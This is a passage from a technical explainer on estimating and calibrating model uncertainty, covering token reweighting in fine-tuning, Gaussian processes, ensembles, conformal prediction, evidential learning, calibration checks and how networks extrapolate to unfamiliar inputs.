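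*PriFT* takes the weights from a frozen copy of the original model, so they stay fixed during training. This stops the runaway sharpening, but the result still differs from the data. According to Hu and colleagues' analysis, the best solution gives each word a probability proportional to its frequency in the data multiplied by the frozen model's probability for it. Suppose the true share of "therefore" is 60%, and the frozen model gives "therefore" 90% and "so" 10%. Even with unlimited data, the trained model would settle at 93% for "therefore", whereas with the ordinary logarithmic loss it would settle at 60%.

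DFT and *PriFT* therefore make a model update less on surprising data while letting it become more confident. Anyone who uses either method and needs reliable probabilities should check calibration afterwards, even if accuracy has improved.

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSFT*, argue that reducing the weight of unlikely data often suppresses the behaviour the model has yet to learn. They give the most weight to tokens that the model predicts with medium confidence, which are neither familiar nor so improbable that they destabilize training. This compromise still gives little weight to a correction to which the model assigns an extremely low probability.

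Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, point out that a weight of zero or more can shrink or enlarge a correction but can't reverse a harmful one. They fine-tune a model normally, freeze the changes, and then learn how strongly to apply each one and whether to reverse it. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on mathematics to 43.6%, about six points above DFT. But the method chooses the strengths that make the model's predictions most certain. Their analysis shows that this helps when the right answer is already the most probable, but otherwise strengthens the wrong answer.

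Hu and colleagues use evidence from outside the model's ordinary predictions. They show a frozen copy of the model the correct final answer and use its probabilities as the weights, so tokens that make that answer more likely get more weight. They report better results on mathematics and programming than ordinary fine-tuning and other weighting methods. The method needs a known answer or some other reliable guide to what the solution should contain.

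Where no such guide exists, repetition can help distinguish noise from a real change, as the second reading did for the jumping direction. If many independent documents contradict the model in the same way, the model is probably out of date, and the builder should keep the full logarithmic loss on those examples. If only one document does, a low weight is safer. Weights that depend only on the model's own probabilities can't reflect this distinction, so the builder has to make it when choosing the data.

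## Estimating and checking uncertainty away from the training data

The Kalman gain depends on P, the learner's model uncertainty. P has a simple formula for an average of thermometer readings but not for a neural network, whose training errors don't show how large P is for inputs unlike its training data. The builder needs some other quantity that grows as inputs become less familiar. The main candidates are distance from the training data and disagreement among models that fit the data equally well.

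### Measuring distance from the data

With a few hundred examples, a Gaussian process usually needs less computation than other methods. It predicts a quantity by assuming that similar inputs have similar outcomes. The builder chooses a kernel, a function that sets how closely the outcomes at two inputs are related. A common choice is k = exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the inputs and ℓ, the length scale, sets how quickly the relation weakens as d grows.

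Suppose the uncertainty has a variance of 1 before any data arrive, and the learner then sees one example with noise variance R. At distance d from that example, its model uncertainty is

1 − k²/(1 + R).

With R = 0.1 and ℓ = 1, the variance is 0.09 at the example, 0.67 at a distance of 1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2. Further out, the example has almost no influence and the variance approaches 1. With many examples, the formula becomes k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + RI)⁻¹k, where K holds the kernel values between training inputs, the vector k holds those between the new input x and the training inputs, and I is the identity matrix.

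The outcomes don't appear in this formula, so the uncertainty depends only on where the data lie and on the chosen kernel and noise. If ℓ were 10, the variance at a distance of 3 would be 0.17 instead of nearly 1. A builder who assumes the world varies more smoothly than it does will therefore get overconfident extrapolation. Estimating ℓ from the training data helps only if the outcomes vary the same way elsewhere.

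The exact calculation takes about eight times as long when the number of examples doubles. For larger datasets, a Bayesian last layer is a cheap alternative. The earlier layers of a network turn each input into a list of numbers called features, and the last layer multiplies the features by weights and adds them up. This method treats only the last layer's weights as uncertain. If φ is the list of features for a new input and Φ holds the features of all the training inputs, the model uncertainty is

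φᵀΛ⁻¹φ, with Λ = ΦᵀΦ/R + I/S,

where S is the variance of each weight before training.

Suppose there is one feature, R = 1, S = 1, and the squared training features add up to 9. The variance at a new feature value φ is then φ²/10, which is 0.1 at φ = 1 and 10 at φ = 10. The uncertainty grows because the feature multiplies any error in the weight.

However, the method measures distance between features, not between inputs. If the network gives a limousine the same features as a bus, the uncertainty for the limousine will be as low as for the bus.

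Fiedler and Lucia (2023), in *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer*, found a further cause of overconfidence. They proved that the variance measures how hard it is to build a new input's features by combining the training features, with a penalty of S/R on any remainder. If a feature is 0 in every training example and 2 for a new input, it adds 4S to the variance, which is 4 if S is 1 and 100 if S is 25. The training examples provide little information about which value of S is right because none of them has such a remainder.

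In Fiedler and Lucia's example with three data points, the penalty that best fitted the training data gave overconfident predictions between and beyond the points. Increasing the penalty hardly changed the fit, so they choose it by testing predictions on separate validation data. Some of the validation inputs must lie outside the region the training data cover, because inputs inside that region would leave the choice of penalty just as uncertain.

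### Measuring disagreement between models

A deep ensemble takes several times as much computation as a single network. The builder trains several networks, often five, from different random starting points and compares their predictions. Training makes the predictions similar on the training data, but they can differ elsewhere.

Zhou (2020), in *Training on test inputs with amortized conditional normalized maximum likelihood*, describes a classifier that has seen only sedans and large buses. It could tell them apart by length or by height. Both rules fit the training data, but for a limousine the length rule predicts "bus" and the height rule predicts "sedan". An ensemble that included networks using each rule would reveal this uncertainty, while any one of those networks alone could be confidently wrong.

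For predicted quantities, the variance of the ensemble's predictions estimates P. For probabilities, researchers usually subtract the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of the average prediction. If two networks both give an event a probability of 0.5, the difference is 0, because both predict that the outcome is noisy. If one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average is still 0.5, but the difference is 0.92 bits out of a possible 1.

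An ensemble can't detect a mistake that all its members share. If five networks predict 11, 12, 12, 12 and 13 and the outcome is 20, their predictions have a standard deviation of 0.6 and their average is wrong by 8. *Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) discusses researchers who consider popular methods fundamentally incomplete because model uncertainty includes bias as well as variance. Training the members on different subsets of the data, or giving them different designs, makes shared mistakes less likely but can't rule them out.

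Conditional normalized maximum likelihood takes more computation but tests for disagreement directly. For each possible answer to a new question, the builder adds the question and that answer to the training data, retrains the model and records the probability it gives that answer. Dividing each probability by their total gives the forecast. If the model gives "bus" 0.95 after retraining with the limousine labeled "bus", and "sedan" 0.90 after retraining with it labeled "sedan", the forecast is 51% "bus" and 49% "sedan". For an ordinary bus, the other training examples would prevent the model from learning "sedan". The probabilities might then be 0.98 and 0.03, which would make the forecast 97% "bus".

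Retraining a large network for every question is impractical, so Zhou's version first summarizes the training data as an approximate probability distribution over the network's parameters. Each answer then takes only a few updates. He tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on corrupted copies of the test images.

All the methods he compared had similar accuracy. His was underconfident on the ordinary images, where the classifiers were usually right. On the corrupted images, a single network and averages over several sampled networks tended to be severely overconfident, and his method was better calibrated. The method can be too cautious because a flexible enough network can learn almost any answer to an isolated question, in which case the method gives even odds. Penalizing large parameters limits this, but the builder has to choose how strong the penalty is.

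### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds an error margin to any existing model's predictions and needs little beyond some held-back data. *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (Ho, Ortner and Wang, 2025) describes the standard recipe. It starts with a model that gives a prediction and a rough uncertainty σ for each input. Each of N held-back examples gets a score, which is the size of the prediction error divided by σ. The scores are then sorted from smallest to largest. For intervals meant to contain at least a share 1 − α of new outcomes, q is the score at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The interval for a new input is the prediction plus or minus qσ.

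With 19 held-back examples and a 90% target, the builder takes the 18th smallest score. If that score is 2.5 and σ is 4 for a new input, the interval extends 2.5 × 4 = 10 on either side of the prediction. The chance that such an interval contains the outcome is between 90% and 95%. "Hit rate" is a clearer name for this chance here than the statistical term "coverage", which also means the share of questions a learner answers.

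The guarantee holds even if σ is inaccurate, but it requires the held-back examples and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order wouldn't change the probability of seeing them. Extrapolation breaks this assumption. If all the held-back inputs lie between 0 and 10 and the new one is 30, the new one is clearly not a random member of the group. The multiplier q is the same for every input, so the interval widens away from the data only if σ grows there.

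Ho and colleagues say that the standard method is highly sensitive to such shifts. They work with models that predict the forces on atoms, where errors depend on how each atom's neighbours are arranged. Using a separate q for each class of arrangement improved the estimates only modestly. They then trained a small network to predict q from the arrangement. This gave up the exact guarantee, but they report that it improved the correlation between stated uncertainty and actual error by an order of magnitude. That is probably a good trade for a builder who needs to know which predictions to distrust.

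In *Conformalised Imprecise Inference for Robust Extrapolation Under Limited Data*, Chen and Ferson (2026) try to extend conformal prediction to extrapolation. They measure each input's distance from the centre of the training data, allowing for how widely each feature varies. On calibration data, they fit a lower and an upper curve that enclose the mismatch between prediction and outcome at each distance. The method widens the prediction by the midpoint of the two curves for inputs no further out than the furthest training example, and by the upper curve beyond that distance. It produces a band of possible probability distributions instead of a single distribution.

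To test this, they sorted eight standard datasets by distance and split each into inner and outer parts. The table gives hit rates on distant inputs in four of the datasets, for models trained on half the available training data. The mean-variance network predicts only a mean and a noise variance, and the sampled networks result averages over networks with randomly drawn weights. The last two columns give the width of Chen and Ferson's band as a multiple of the range that holds the middle 90% of outcomes.

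| Dataset | Hit rate, mean-variance network | Hit rate, sampled networks | Hit rate, Chen and Ferson | Band width, nearby inputs | Band width, distant inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 15% | 94% | 100% | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Yacht | 46% | 89% | 100% | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Concrete | 62% | 99% | 100% | 2.5 | 13.0 |
| Power plant | 73% | 100% | 100% | 65 | 75 |

Because the mean-variance network estimates noise but not model uncertainty, its hit rate on distant inputs was below 90% on all eight datasets and as low as 15% on one.

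Chen and Ferson's method had a 100% hit rate on all eight datasets, but the width of its intervals makes this less impressive. A band 75 times as wide as the usual range of outcomes contains almost anything, so a user learns nothing from it about the power plant. The sampled networks already had hit rates of at least 99% on six of the eight datasets, and the published comparison doesn't give their widths. The upper curve is also a polynomial, so it is itself an extrapolation beyond the furthest calibration point. The method is a sensible way to make intervals widen with distance, but these tests don't show that it widens them by the right amount.

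Conformal intervals also can't supply P, because they describe the total error, which combines noise and model uncertainty. As the earlier example with a total variance of 16 showed, the total doesn't determine how far to revise.

### Training a network to report its own model uncertainty

Ensembles take a lot of computation, so researchers have tried to train a single network to estimate its own model uncertainty, an approach called evidential deep learning. For a yes-or-no event, the network outputs two positive numbers, a and b, instead of a probability. These define a beta distribution over the possible probabilities of the event. The distribution has mean a/(a + b) and narrows as a + b grows.

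For a coin, the parameters a and b of a beta distribution can be set to one more than the number of heads and tails observed. Before any tosses, a and b are both 1 and the distribution has a standard deviation of 0.29. After 5,000 heads and 5,000 tails, the standard deviation is 0.005. A network that learned to output a and b could provide both a prediction and a measure of the evidence for it. For more than two outcomes, researchers use a generalization called the Dirichlet distribution.

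The difficulty is finding a loss that teaches the network the right width. If Q is the distribution the network reports, a typical evidential loss is

average of L(p, y) over Q + λ × KL(Q, uniform).

Here L is an ordinary loss for probability p and outcome y, KL measures how far Q is from a uniform distribution, and λ is a number the builder chooses.

The first term rewards false certainty. When the event happens, the average squared loss over Q is (1 − m)² + v, where m is the mean of Q and v its variance. Any variance raises the loss, so the loss is lowest at v = 0 even when the network has seen only a few examples. Another version applies the loss to the mean alone, so every value of v gives the same loss and training does not favor any of them.

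The second term keeps v above 0, but then λ determines its size. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out the best outputs for several widely used methods. For an event with probability p, they are

a = 1 + p/λ and b = 1 + (1 − p)/λ.

With λ = 0.01 and a fair coin, both numbers are 51, as if the network had seen 100 tosses. The standard deviation is 0.05, and it is still 0.05 after a million tosses. With λ = 0.001 it would be 0.016. Shen and colleagues also varied the amount of training data in experiments with real images. With more data, accuracy rose but the reported model uncertainty stayed almost constant. A learner that used this uncertainty as P would keep revising by the same fraction no matter how much data it had seen.

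Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, looked for a better loss, one equivalent to a proper scoring rule for reports of model uncertainty, and concluded that there seems to be none.

Suppose one learner is sure that its coin is fair, and another is sure that its coin always lands on the same side but thinks that side is equally likely to be heads or tails. Both give heads a probability of one half on the next toss. So for any given report, a loss computed from that report and a single toss has the same expected value for both learners. The best report for one is therefore also the best for the other, and no such loss can make each learner do strictly best by reporting its own belief.

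This argument covers every loss of this kind, but it doesn't rule out an honest report tying for best. Bengs and colleagues' theorem is meant to rule out such ties for two broad families of loss. The first contains continuous losses that are lower exactly when the report's mean gives the outcome a higher probability. The second contains losses that treat errors between different classes roughly alike but sometimes favour a lower mean probability for the outcome, for instance because a large λ rewards wide distributions. Bengs and colleagues acknowledge that the two families don't cover every loss.

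The January 2023 version states the claim about the first class too strongly. The squared loss applied to the mean of Q belongs to that class, and an honest report does minimize its expected value. But every other report with the same mean also minimizes it, so the practical conclusion still holds that the loss gives the learner no incentive to report its model uncertainty honestly.

Two tosses of the same coin would distinguish the learners, because the second predicts with certainty that the tosses will match. Ordinary training data rarely include repeated outcomes for identical inputs, and a single outcome for each input isn't enough for a network to estimate its model uncertainty. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning about model uncertainty requires a prior, a starting assumption about what is likely. The kernel of a Gaussian process and the starting variance S of the last layer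 are such assumptions. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022), the forerunner of this work, points out that model uncertainty isn't a property of the data, so the data contain no true value for a network to learn.

Later work has mostly sharpened the criticism. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) compared the uncertainty from evidential networks with a calculated reference. They drew 100 training sets from a known process, trained an ordinary network on each, and took the spread of the predictions as the uncertainty a network should output. The training inputs ranged from 0 to 0.5, and the test inputs from 0 to 1.

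Without the λ term, evidential networks produced almost no uncertainty, except in the version that applies the loss to the mean, where results changed from run to run. With the λ term, the spread was wider but still far from the reference, especially where there were no data. Changing λ by orders of magnitude didn't fix this. Jürgens and colleagues describe λ as setting a budget of uncertainty for the training examples, unrelated to how much the network has learned.

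Shen and colleagues found that the proofs in the 2022 paper wrongly treated the entropy of a completely certain distribution as zero instead of minus infinity, but their own analysis led to a similar conclusion. They also suggest that evidential methods have worked well in practice because these methods tend to give larger values of a + b to familiar inputs than to unfamiliar ones, which makes them usable as detectors of unusual inputs. A correct ranking is enough for detection but not for weighting errors, which requires weights of the right size.

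The proposed remedy is to train several networks on random subsets of the data and then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This spread gives the evidential network a target to learn from, and the method was among the best at detecting unfamiliar images and identifying likely mistakes. Training the extra networks takes more computation, but only the evidential network needs to run afterwards.

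Some researchers still knowingly use the version that takes less computation. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), on learning from clicks on ranked results, accepts the criticism but treats the evidential estimate as a useful proxy. It adds an entropy term that spreads probability over explanations that fit about equally well, and stops training early to keep the probability from concentrating on one. The estimate is reasonable for deciding which cases to examine first, but it shouldn't be used to set P.

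### Lowering a classifier's confidence

Classifiers have simpler corrections that lower confidence without estimating model uncertainty. Three of them change the loss during training.

Label smoothing replaces the target of 1 for the correct class with 1 − ε + ε/K and the targets of 0 with ε/K, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01, so pushing a prediction towards certainty eventually raises the loss.

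Focal loss multiplies the logarithmic loss by a power of the error, giving −(1 − p)^γ ln p, where p is the probability of the correct class. The resulting error weight is

(1 − p)^γ − γp(1 − p)^(γ−1) ln p.

With γ = 2, the weight is 1.22 when p is 0.1 and 0.03 when p is 0.9. Training therefore does very little to raise a probability that is already high.

With the entropy penalty, the loss is −ln p − βH, where H is the prediction's entropy and β sets the penalty's strength. Spreading probability over several classes lowers the loss directly.

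None of these losses is a strictly proper scoring rule. The table shows what a network trained on unlimited data would output for a yes-or-no event.

| Loss | True probability 0.7 | True probability 0.9 | True probability 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Focal, γ = 2 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Entropy penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

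These corrections improve calibration when the distortion roughly cancels the overconfidence that comes from overfitting. The two aren't guaranteed to be the same size, so a network may become underconfident if it overfits little or stay overconfident if it overfits a lot.

Temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* recommended in 2017, avoids this guesswork. After training, the builder divides the raw scores by a number T and picks the T that gives the lowest logarithmic loss on held-back data. For two classes, this raises the odds to the power 1/T. With T = 2, a forecast of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and one of 0.9 becomes 0.75. The most probable class stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Jordahn and colleagues' rescaling of predicted variances, described earlier, serves the same purpose when a model predicts quantities.

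All four corrections can reduce overconfidence on shifted inputs because they lower confidence everywhere. But they cannot lower it more for an unfamiliar input than for a familiar one with the same raw scores. Suppose a temperature of 2 is right for ordinary data, where forecasts of 0.99 are right 91% of the time. If only 70% of such forecasts are right on shifted data, the temperature there should be 5.4. Fitting the temperature on ordinary data will therefore leave the model overconfident after the shift, while fitting it on shifted data will make the model underconfident on ordinary data.

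An ensemble, a Gaussian process or a Bayesian last layer can give different uncertainty estimates for different inputs, so it makes sense to start with one of these and use temperature scaling to adjust the overall level of confidence. Training the ensemble members with a strong focal loss as well would make it harder to tell whether a forecast has low confidence because of noise, missing data or the loss.

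### Checking the forecasts

A reliability diagram is the usual first check. The builder sorts forecasts into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the weighted average of the gaps mentioned earlier:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of forecasts in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

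Suppose a classifier makes ten forecasts and gets the ones with confidences of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.96 wrong.

| Bin | Confidences | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.7 | 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.7–0.9 | 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 0.92, 0.94, 0.96, 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The ECE is 0.14. Ten forecasts are far too few for a real test, because a single outcome can change the result substantially. If the forecast of 0.96 had been right, the ECE would have been 0.08. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Putting all ten forecasts in one bin gives 0.10, because the first bin's underconfidence then cancels some of the overconfidence in the others. Hoarau notes that the ECE approaches the true calibration error only as both the number of forecasts and the number of bins grow.

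The ECE also doesn't measure whether the classifier is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. A risk–coverage curve shows this. The builder ranks the answers by confidence and plots the error rate among the most confident ones against the share kept, called the coverage. In the example, the error rate is 30% at full coverage, 25% at 80% coverage and 17% at 60%. If confidence ranks the answers well, the curve keeps falling as coverage shrinks. Here it rises again to 25% at 40% coverage and 50% at 20%, because the second most confident answer was wrong. A higher answer threshold would have made this learner less reliable, although with so few forecasts this may be chance.

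ECE and the risk–coverage curve detect different faults. The earlier forecaster who gives the same chance of rain every morning can have an ECE of zero, but those forecasts don't rank any morning as more certain than another. Temperature scaling can fix a poor ECE, but for two classes it doesn't change the risk–coverage curve because it keeps the forecasts in the same order. Improving a poor curve requires a better source of uncertainty.

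### When averages hide overconfidence

A model can pass these checks and still be overconfident where it extrapolates. Suppose it makes 1,000 forecasts, each with 90% confidence. It gets 837 of the 900 forecasts for familiar inputs right (93%), but only 63 of the 100 for unfamiliar inputs. In total, 900 of the 1,000 forecasts are right, so the ECE is zero even though the model's confidence on unfamiliar inputs is 27 percentage points too high.

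Conformal prediction has the same weakness even without a shift, because its guarantee holds only on average over all inputs. Intervals that contain the true value 90% of the time overall can still be too wide for common cases and too narrow for rare ones.

Hoarau proposes a check that can find some of these cases for ensembles and other models that give a spread of predictions as well as an average. A model passes if, among inputs with the same average and spread, the event happens at a rate equal to that average. In the example, the ensemble's members might agree on the familiar inputs and disagree on the unfamiliar ones, while averaging 0.9 on both. Testing the two groups separately would then reveal the overconfidence that the combined ECE does not show.

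An equivalent version of the check compares the ensemble's variance with the average squared distance between its members' predictions and the true frequency. If the frequency is f, the average prediction m and the variance v, this average is (f − m)² + v, which equals v only when f = m. For the unfamiliar inputs, with f = 0.63, m = 0.9 and v = 0.02, it is 0.093, nearly five times the variance.

Hoarau also proves that in a model that passes, the spread gives no further information about the outcome once the average is known. So if forecasts of 0.9 prove right less often when the members disagree, the average forecast is too high in those cases and should come down. In Hoarau's experiments, methods differed substantially on this check even when their predictions were about equally accurate. The check depends on the members disagreeing. If they all make the same mistake about unfamiliar inputs,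 it groups those inputs with the familiar ones.

The most direct test is to measure calibration on data chosen or altered to differ from the training data. A random split doesn't do this because it puts the same kinds of input on both sides. A hospital that wants to know how a diagnostic model will perform elsewhere should hold back all the patients from one or more hospitals. If the concern is change over time, the builder should hold back the most recent period. Where no natural groups exist, the builder can hold back the inputs furthest from the centre of the data, as Chen and Ferson did, or corrupt the inputs by increasing amounts, as in Zhou's image tests.

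The results are most useful when the builder reports them separately for each distance or degree of corruption. Chen and Ferson, for instance, sort their test inputs into bins by distance and compare hit rates and band widths across the bins. If the hit rate falls with distance, the uncertainty grows too slowly. It probably grows too fast if the hit rate stays near 100% while the bands widen rapidly.

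Each bin needs enough examples. With 100 unfamiliar inputs and an accuracy of 63%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so a gap of 27 points between confidence and accuracy is very unlikely to be chance. With ten inputs, the standard error would be about 15 points, and the same gap could be chance. The builder should also use separate shifted data for tuning and for the final test, because a model whose temperature or last-layer penalty was chosen on one hospital's patients will look better calibrated there than at the next hospital.

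Tests on shifted data cover only the kinds of shift that their designers thought to include. Good calibration on blurred photographs is weak evidence of good calibration on photographs of objects the classifier has never seen. Blur removes information from a familiar image, while a new object may look clear and resemble a class it doesn't belong to.

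## Setting what the learner does with unfamiliar inputs

A test on shifted data can reveal that a learner is overconfident, but changing the weights on its training errors won't reliably fix this. Suppose three training examples have inputs of 0, 1 and 2 and outcomes of 0, 1 and 2. The function f(x) = x fits them exactly. So does f(x) = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2), because the added term is zero at all three inputs. At x = 10, the first function predicts 10 and the second predicts 730. Both functions have zero error on every training example, so their weighted errors are also zero whatever the weights, and reweighting can't favour one function over the other.

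Weights on examples have more influence on a learner too simple to fit them all. A straight line fitted to scattered points tilts towards the points with the largest weights, which changes its predictions everywhere. But a large neural network can fit nearly everything it trains on, so its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs depends mostly on its structure, its initial parameters and the training procedure. The builder needs to know what such a network does with those inputs by default and how to change it.

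### Why confidence can grow with distance

Many networks use the ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that classifiers using this function become arbitrarily confident as an input moves away from the data in almost any direction.

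A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class's raw score is a linear function of the input. As an input is multiplied by a growing number α, it eventually enters a region that extends to infinity and stays there. From then on, each class's score changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the highest score and the others keeps growing. With two classes and a gap of 0.2α, the network's confidence is 0.55 at α = 1, 0.88 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 50. The argument fails only if two classes' scores have exactly the same slope, which is very unlikely in a normally trained network.

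Temperature scaling only shifts the problem to larger values of α. With a temperature of 2, the network reaches a confidence of 0.99995 at α = 100 instead of 50. A confidence threshold for answering doesn't help either, since the confidence on these inputs eventually exceeds any threshold below 1 as α grows.

Classifiers whose scores depend on distance don't have this problem. In a radial basis function network, each training example's contribution to the scores shrinks with distance, much like the kernel of a Gaussian process. Far from all the examples, the scores are nearly equal, and Hein and colleagues prove that each of K classes then gets a probability close to 1/K.

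The theorem about ReLU networks doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until a network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. When they moved the pixels back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still got a confidence above 95%. Valid images can therefore cause extreme overconfidence, although these came from a deliberate search.

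### Reversion to the best constant prediction

Ordinary unfamiliar inputs often have a milder effect. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), Kang, Setlur and colleagues found that a network's predictions tend to approach a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is often close to the one that gives the lowest average training loss, which is the best prediction the network could make without seeing the input.

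The best constant prediction depends on the loss. Under logarithmic loss, it is the frequency of each class in the training data, so a classifier trained on ten equally common classes reverts towards 0.1 for each. Under squared error, it is the average outcome. Under Gaussian NLL, it is the average and variance of all the outcomes, so a network that reverts to it predicts more noise for unfamiliar inputs.

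Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on inputs that differed in various ways:

| Training data | Unfamiliar test data |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | The same kinds of image with added corruptions |
| ImageNet photographs | Sketches and artistic renditions |
| Product images of household objects | Photographs, clip art and art |
| Skin lesions | Patients from other countries |
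| Faces, to estimate age | Blurred faces |
| Living things | New subtypes of the same classes |
| Non-living things | New subtypes of the same classes |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users |

Researchers measured unfamiliarity by training a small classifier to distinguish each test set from the training data. A score of 0.5 meant it couldn't tell them apart, and a score of 1 meant it always could. Predictions generally moved closer to the best constant as this score rose. The pattern held for three losses and for both convolutional networks and transformers.

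The Amazon result is weaker evidence than the others. Kang and colleagues kept only the reviews that the model had misclassified, to make the shift larger. Models are often less confident about their mistakes even on familiar data, so this selection alone could move the average prediction towards the constant.

In their explanation, each layer multiplies its features by a matrix of weights and then adds bias terms, which are the same for every input. Training adapts the weights to the usual directions of the training examples' features. Suppose a layer multiplies the first of two features by 3 and ignores the second. A familiar input with features (2, 0) produces a signal of 6. An unfamiliar one with features (0.5, 1.9) has almost the same overall size but produces a signal of only 1.5. After several layers like this, little of the unfamiliar input's signal remains, so the biases mostly determine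 the output.

In networks trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Kang and colleagues found that the signal in later layers shrank as inputs became less familiar. For digits and CIFAR-10, they also calculated what a network would output if the signal near the end were zero, and the result closely matched the best constant output. Their mathematical analysis of a simplified network with inputs of limited size supports part of this account. It shows that the output becomes small if the features lie outside a narrow set of directions, but not that unfamiliar inputs will produce such features.

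They also report exceptions. When they altered images of digits to fool a network, the features grew and the predictions moved away from the constant. The age-estimating network reverted to the constant when faces were blurred, but not when impulse noise changed scattered pixels. It predicted higher ages as this noise increased, perhaps because it had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles. In both exceptions, an unfamiliar input strongly activated features the network had learned to detect.

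### When each result applies

Both results can hold for the same network because the signal depends on an input's size as well as its direction. Suppose the signal is the input's size multiplied by its overlap with the directions the weights use. A familiar input with size 10 and overlap 0.9 gives a signal of 9. An unfamiliar one with size 10 and overlap 0.1 gives a signal of 1, which the biases may outweigh. Making the unfamiliar input 20 times as large raises its signal to 20, which exceeds the familiar input's 9. Hein and colleagues increased the size without limit, while the unfamiliar inputs in Kang and colleagues' study mostly had ordinary sizes but unusual content.

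Reversion can also stop well short of the constant. Hein and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.95 on its own test images and 0.80 on pictures of house numbers. House numbers don't belong to any of the ten classes, so 0.80 is still far too high. Reversion tends to help, but it isn't reliable enough to use as a safeguard.

Size errors are easier to catch. If someone enters an income in pence instead of pounds, the number is 100 times too large, and a range check will reject it before it reaches the network. The same check would miss the noise images described above, because all their pixels were in the valid range.

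### Choosing a cautious fallback

If a learner reverts to the best constant on unfamiliar inputs, the builder can influence its behaviour there by choosing a penalty that makes the constant cautious. Kang and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that predicted the reward for each possible action and took the action with the highest predicted reward. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 4 and abstaining earned 0.

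With ten equally likely classes, a guess that ignores the input is right one time in ten. Its average reward is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5.

The best constant prediction is therefore −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining, so a network that reverts to it will abstain. In tests on four image datasets, the reward-predicting network abstained more often as the images became less familiar, while an ordinary classifier always picked the most probable class. The two earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward-predicting network increasingly outperformed the classifier as the shift grew.

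This comparison makes reward prediction look more necessary than it is. The ordinary classifier had no training examples in which abstaining was the right choice, but it would also have abstained if its probabilities had reverted to 0.1 per class and the builder had applied the 0.8 answer threshold these rewards imply. Kang and colleagues show that the fallback action depends on how the builder sets up the task, even when performance on familiar data is the same. They don't claim that their method is the best way to abstain.

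The fallback can be dangerous when one class is much more common than the others. Suppose 95% of the scans used to train a medical system are healthy, and the rewards are the same as above. Always answering "healthy" scores 0.95 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75 on average, which beats abstaining. A system that reverts to the best constant answer will therefore call a strange scan healthy. To make it abstain, the builder needs a penalty above 19 for each missed illness. A penalty of 30, for example, lowers the average to −0.55, so abstaining becomes the better fallback.

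### Unfamiliar examples in fine-tuning

Language models need a different calculation because they already have general knowledge from pretraining, the training on large amounts of text before fine-tuning. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Kang, Wallace and colleagues propose that a model's fallback for unfamiliar inputs depends mainly on fine-tuning examples about things it didn't learn in pretraining.

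Fine-tuning can connect a question to its answer when the model already has the relevant knowledge, but that connection is hard to learn when it doesn't. The model can still lower its loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions usually look like, and it gives the same kind of answer to unfamiliar questions later. If those training answers are detailed and confident, the model learns to give detailed, confident answers about things it doesn't know.

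Kang and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They measured how unfamiliar each question was by checking how badly the model answered it before fine-tuning. In one experiment, which used multiple-choice questions with options A to D, they fine-tuned one model on data where the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters, and another on data where the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C, in equal numbers. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25% for each letter, and the second's approached 50% each for B and C.

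Another experiment used trivia questions with short answers. A model fine-tuned only on correct answers gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. A second model, whose unfamiliar training questions had "I don't know" as their answer, said "I don't know" more often as questions became less familiar. A third model saw just as many "I don't know" answers, but these weren't matched to unfamiliar questions. It said "I don't know" about as often for familiar questions as for unfamiliar ones. Adding examples of caution is therefore not enough, because the model learns when to be cautious from the questions paired with "I don't know".

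Kang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. With four options, a blind guess earns

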